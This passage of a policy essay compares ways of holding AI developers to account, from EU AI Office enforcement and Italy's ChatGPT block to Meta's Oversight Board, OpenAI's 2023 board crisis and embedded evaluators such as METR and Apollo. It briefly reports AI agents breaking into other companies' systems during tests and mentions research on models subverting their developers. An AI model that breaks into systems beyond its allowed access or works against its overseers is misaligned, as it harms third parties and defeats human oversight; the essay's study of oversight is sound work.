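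The office could also bring a case over the failure to report the RubyGems attack. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the office would have to prove only that OpenAI should have reported the attack, not that its containment was bad. The public would understand such a case more easily than one about training data. But OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover the test. It could add that the attack happened in May, before the office had the power to fine, and the office would have to reply that the failure to report continued after 2 August.

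Some campaigners object to putting the agents first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) in August that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights. Her warning is fair, especially for an office with so few staff. But the incidents still deserve priority, partly because agents that break into other companies' systems can harm people who never chose to use those agents.

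Stanciuc names only OpenAI and Anthropic when describing the cases in preparation. If the office opens those cases, it should explain how it is treating Google, whose model also entered three companies' systems. The office may have a good reason to treat Google differently, such as fuller answers or different facts, but outsiders cannot judge that reason unless the office states it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

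Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, took a much bolder first step than the AI Office. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. Eleven days later the Garante announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data. It argued that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it switched ChatGPT off in Italy.

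In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added information about how it used data, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training and asked Italians to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it was withdrawn. OpenAI wanted European customers, so unlike Clearview it had a reason to obey a regulator that could not seize its assets.

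The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the block cut the output of Italian software developers on GitHub by about half in the first two business days, after which output recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to get around the block. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate, but the government did not override it.

Some of OpenAI's compliance was nominal, because at first its age check only asked users to state their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly because it still had no proper age verification. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The emergency order therefore changed more than the fine did, and it took days rather than 21 months.

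One case cannot show that emergency orders generally work better. In 2023 OpenAI was new to dealing with European regulators and had good reason to want their goodwill. A company that has since hired teams of lawyers might have fought the order. The Garante was also applying a data-protection law that had been in force for five years, so it had stronger precedents than the AI Office has. The AI Act has no clear equivalent of the Garante's emergency order for general-purpose models, so the office has to use slower tools even though the problem is moving faster.

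The Garante used the same method in January 2025, when it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, although people could still reach the service in other ways. A block affects even a company that ignores fines, but it relies on app stores and internet providers to cooperate.

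### South Korea's delay of fines

South Korea's privacy regulator responded far more mildly to the same ChatGPT bug. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report promptly that the bug had exposed the data of 687 Koreans. The case was easy to prove, but companies learned very little from it because the fine was too small for anyone to contest.

The country has since passed a broader law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care, and assess the safety of the most powerful models. The science ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

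The delay has a good justification. A survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect found that only about 2% had a plan for complying with it. Fining the rest would have produced many cases against small companies and probably a campaign to repeal the law. The ministry gave up little by waiting, since the highest fine is 30 million won (around $20,000). Even after the delay ends, a fine of that size hardly matters to a large foreign developer.

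The European grace period was more useful because much larger fines followed it. According to Mätzler, the August requests show that the office expected providers to have spent the year checking whether the Act's rules applied to them, drafting documents and appointing a representative. A grace period can build enforcement power if the regulator says what companies must have ready by the end and then asks to see it. South Korea's ministry will be able to do the same from January 2027, though with weaker penalties.

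### American states and a proposed federal board

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The best-known accusation under the law came from a private watchdog, the Midas Project. It claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies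 to their own promises, since a company that wrote a promise can claim to know what it meant.

Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November over the Hugging Face attack asks for $2,500 per violation, the maximum under California's unfair-competition law. That law is decades old, covers nearly every kind of business and has no exemption for research. An SB 53 claim over the attack would be difficult, because most of that law's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this was a computer break-in. On precedent, one of the four factors, Bonta's case scores much better than an AI Office case over the same attack would.

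The lawsuit could also produce evidence, because lawyers on both sides can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. If that evidence becomes public, the AI Office could use it to check the company's answers to the Office's questions. OpenAI may settle to keep the evidence private, and California would then get new safeguards without a ruling that other developers' lawyers would have to study. Bonta also knows the company well from October 2025, when OpenAI made safety commitments so that he would not oppose its corporate restructuring.

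New York has had nothing to enforce yet because its RAISE Act takes effect only in January. The first violations may be late or missing filings, which carry the smallest penalties. Illinois's law covers the development of models and not just their release, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), though its main disclosure duties still start at deployment. California also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Both states have thus partly closed the gap in oversight of unreleased models that the AI Office has to argue about.

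A federal regulator is still only a proposal. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The board would evaluate AI risks and set binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, 250 times New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement.

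By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto. A board inside the Commerce Department would also work under a secretary whom the president can dismiss, which would make it easier for a company with friends in the White House to get a case dropped.

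Mills also describes a House draft from June that would block state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people use AI. If Congress passed that draft without the Senate bill, states would lose much of their power over how developers build and test models, and no federal board would take over that role.

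## Review boards that depend on the company they review

Some overseers depend on the company they review, whereas a board in the Commerce Department would answer to a president. The company decides what these overseers see, may pay for their work and can let the arrangement lapse. Usually no law requires it to act on their findings. Meta's Oversight Board, which has worked this way since 2020, has the longest record among them.

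### What Meta lets its Oversight Board decide

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the planned Board as a kind of supreme court for Facebook. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it and added $150 million in 2022. A trust is safer than a yearly grant because Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the money will eventually run out, and the Board has no other funder of that size.

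People who have lost an appeal inside Facebook or Instagram can take their case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The Board's broader recommendations, such as rewriting a rule or suspending an account, are only advice. Meta has to reply to them publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse them.

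The Board issued its first five rulings on 28 January 2021, and four went against Facebook. None of them burdened the company much. In one case, Facebook's software had removed a Brazilian woman's pictures of breast cancer symptoms because they showed nipples. Facebook restored the post after the Board took the case, and then asked the Board to drop it. The Board ruled anyway. This was probably its best early decision, because otherwise the company could have escaped any ruling by reversing its decision on the post under review. The Board also recommended that Facebook improve its detection of such images. In one month of 2023, Meta's improved software sent human reviewers 2,500 posts about breast cancer that it would previously have removed.

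In another case, a French post criticised a health agency for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. Facebook restored the post, as it had to, but rejected the Board's advice to soften its rules on medical misinformation.

### The ruling on Donald Trump's account

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and two weeks later it asked the Board to review the decision. On 5 May the Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that followed clear rules. In June Facebook changed the suspension to two years and published rules for penalising public figures during unrest. It lifted the suspension in early 2023.

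Comparing the ruling to Marbury v. Madison is too generous, though several commentators did so because Facebook got the result it wanted while the Board claimed the power to judge Facebook's procedures. Any lawyer could cite Marshall's opinion in courts that the president did not own, but only the Board can hold Meta to the Trump ruling. Facebook had also asked for the review, and many people suspected that it wanted someone else to take the blame. The Board avoided that blame by sending the choice of penalty back to Facebook.

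The case also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for information. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also told the Board that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts, affected only a small number of decisions. The Board had no way to check this itself. That September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system covered about 5.8 million users, and Facebook admitted that it should not have said cross-check affected only a small number of decisions.

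### When Meta refused or didn't ask

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened in a live video to have his opponents beaten. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. On 29 June, less than a month before an election, the Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen for six months. Meta removed the video, but in August it refused to suspend him, arguing that this would not fit its policies. By then his government had barred the Board's members from Cambodia and his party had won the election without serious opposition.

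Meta risked little by removing one video, but it could have lost access to the country by suspending a head of government. The Board still got Meta to refuse publicly and give reasons, which journalists and campaigners could attack, but this didn't help the people Hun Sen had threatened.

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the company loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta could have asked the Board for advice before making these changes, but didn't. In its first statement, the Board welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. In April it published 11 decisions together, criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights, but Meta kept its new approach.

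Meta can rewrite the rules its Oversight Board applies whenever it likes, whereas a government that wants to override a constitutional court usually needs votes in parliament, and sometimes a two-thirds majority. Meta keeps this power even if it obeys every ruling, because the Board has authority over individual posts but not over the rules.

In January 2026 the Board took its first case about whether Meta had been right to disable an account permanently, a kind of decision users had long wanted it to review. Thomas Hughes, who used to run the Board's administration, now heads Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the Board's trust. The EU's Digital Services Act gives such bodies a legal basis and requires platforms to deal with them in good faith, but their decisions don't bind the platforms.

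### What the implementation figures leave out

The Board made 191 recommendations between January 2021 and April 2023, according to its 2022 annual report. Meta had fully or partly carried out, or reported progress on, about two-thirds of them. By late 2025 the Board counted more than 300 recommendations and put the share at about three-quarters.

In March 2023 Meta responded to the Board's 32 recommendations on cross-check. It accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, rejected five and was still considering one. Its acceptance rate was 81% if partial acceptance counts and 34% if it doesn't. One rejected recommendation was to publicly label certain accounts that received special treatment, which would have let outsiders see how the system worked.

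The totals count a change to a help page the same as a change to a major policy. Meta also supplies much of the evidence, which the Board tries to address by separating the changes that published information confirms from those that Meta only reports. The Board may avoid recommending things it knows Meta will refuse, which is the selection bias that inflates courts' compliance rates. A recommendation that Meta carried out in 2022 still counts as a success if Meta later changes the policy around it.

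In 2022 users sent the Board about 1.3 million appeals, and it published only 12 full decisions. It probably had more influence through the cases it shortlisted. That year Meta looked again at 50 shortlisted posts and decided that it had been wrong about 32. This suggests that Meta makes many mistakes that nobody reviews, though its error rate for ordinary posts should be much lower because the Board picks difficult ones.

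### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more legal power than Meta's Oversight Board. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, their duty was to humanity and not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

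By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

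The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had rushed, without warning important partners or hearing Altman's reply, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI never published the full findings, and the lawyers were working for directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

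Helen Toner, one of the four, gave the directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from them for years. By her account, they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, he did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he misinformed them about the company's safety processes. She said he also tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked, and that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied by pointing to the review and to the employees who had wanted Altman back.

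Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had for at least a year considered removing Altman, and had waited until most of the directors were no longer close to Altman. This planning covered only the votes on the board. The directors had no agreement with Microsoft, no senior manager who would hold the staff together and no public explanation ready. If Toner's account is right, secrecy before the vote made sense. Her account explains less well why the directors gave no examples over the following weekend, when employees were deciding whom to believe. Publishing examples could have exposed the executives who had given the directors evidence, and might not have changed the minds of employees with shares to sell.

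The staff's letter claimed the directors had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors may have been right, but the threat was empty because, if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have continued the same work without any nonprofit board overseeing them.

OpenAI's directors lost their power within five days of dismissing Sam Altman, while Meta's Oversight Board still exists after six years of smaller decisions. The Board has survived partly because it can't do anything as threatening as dismissing Mark Zuckerberg, so its record doesn't show that OpenAI's directors could have kept Altman out by starting with smaller decisions.

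### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. Anthropic acted first, announcing in October that staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six of them use company equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

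Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

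| Evaluator and host | What it can examine | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, with six staff | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, with six staff for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | OpenAI approves its staff, decides on further access and bars results about internal-only models |
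| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI agrees the run, access and resources in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

All four can publish something, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material and, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, can also request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so.

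The ban on results about internal-only models matters most, because one such model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment.

Transluce depends on OpenAI for access more than for money. OpenAI doesn't need to expel an evaluator that annoys it, because the pilots end on their own. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite in its first report. The nonprofit METR ran an earlier exercise with four developers, which included an option to exit silently. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good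 relations with companies had shaped the process.

### What a critical report would test

METR has already criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.

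METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was doing some of the research. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing these publications, but they are a weak test of its tolerance for unwelcome findings. Its managers broadly agreed with the estimate, which supports Amodei's argument that developers should slow down. It would be a harder test if METR reported, just before a valuable release, that a model was unsafe when Anthropic's own staff thought it was safe. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic asked for more redactions than usual, postponed the release or let METR's staff stay.

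OpenAI's first reports, probably due in early 2027, could bring a similar test. For example, Apollo might find that training had rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI's agreement does not let it redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but findings often depend on confidential evidence to be convincing.

### What takes the place of fines

An evaluator's main sanction is publication, which works best when the evaluator can also report what the company removed. METR's statement about the redactions allowed British MPs to ask for the missing material. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about it on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the full report because its contents could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding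 it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's committee is itself weak. It can formally order people to produce documents, but the House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. It can still succeed when the person holding the documents is in the UK. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London, after officials warned him he could be fined or imprisoned. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed the proposal.

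Evaluators can also threaten to resign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator wants a fix that would cost the company 20 by delaying a release. The evaluator's public resignation would cost the company 50 if customers and officials paid attention, and there is a 30% chance that they would. The expected loss is 15, so the company lets the evaluator resign. If regulators required the company to have an outside evaluator, losing one might cost it another 30. That would raise the expected loss to 45, and the company would agree to the fix. It would agree even if the evaluator planned to leave silently, because the rule would make a silent exit cost 30 instead of nothing.

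The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, with some exceptions. But a company that loses one evaluator can invite a friendlier one, and it can also choose among public testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A regulator could limit this choice by keeping its own list of acceptable evaluators.

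Contract terms can let evaluators bypass hostile managers. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which will also receive its unredacted findings, even if the public never sees all of them. The committee can halt a model's release under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the think tank GovAI and elsewhere, recommends clear escalation routes, continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's short pilots meet only some of these recommendations.

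Regulators can supply the enforcement power that evaluators lack. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from Anthropic, possibly including the evidence that METR could not publish. Unlike Byrne, the Office can fine a company for refusing. METR would already have done the difficult work of identifying which documents matter.

### Whether these bodies mainly protect the company

Critics have long suspected that companies create review boards to look accountable. In September 2020, before Meta's Oversight Board had taken a case, the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr launched the rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board", made up of the company's critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that presenting METR as a meaningful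 check looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The reply is that the alternative is currently often no access at all. Without METR, Byrne's committee would not know that the most informative evidence exists. Meta's Oversight Board forced the company to explain decisions it would otherwise have left unexplained. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedded evaluators a good first step that may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

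The critics are right that METR lacks authority, as Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks shows. American bank examiners get their access from law, and obstructing them is a crime. METR's staff have no such legal protection and cannot order changes. Even bank examiners can be too close to the bank. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, said that her managers fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman.

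But the evaluators don't necessarily do harm. They would if legislators treated them as a substitute for inspectors with legal powers, or if the public mistook a heavily redacted report for proof of safety. Anthropic has invited METR in and also asked for AI safety legislation, which is some evidence against the accusation that it wants evaluators instead of laws. Its support for laws would be stronger evidence if those laws gave outside evaluators a right of access that Anthropic could not withdraw.
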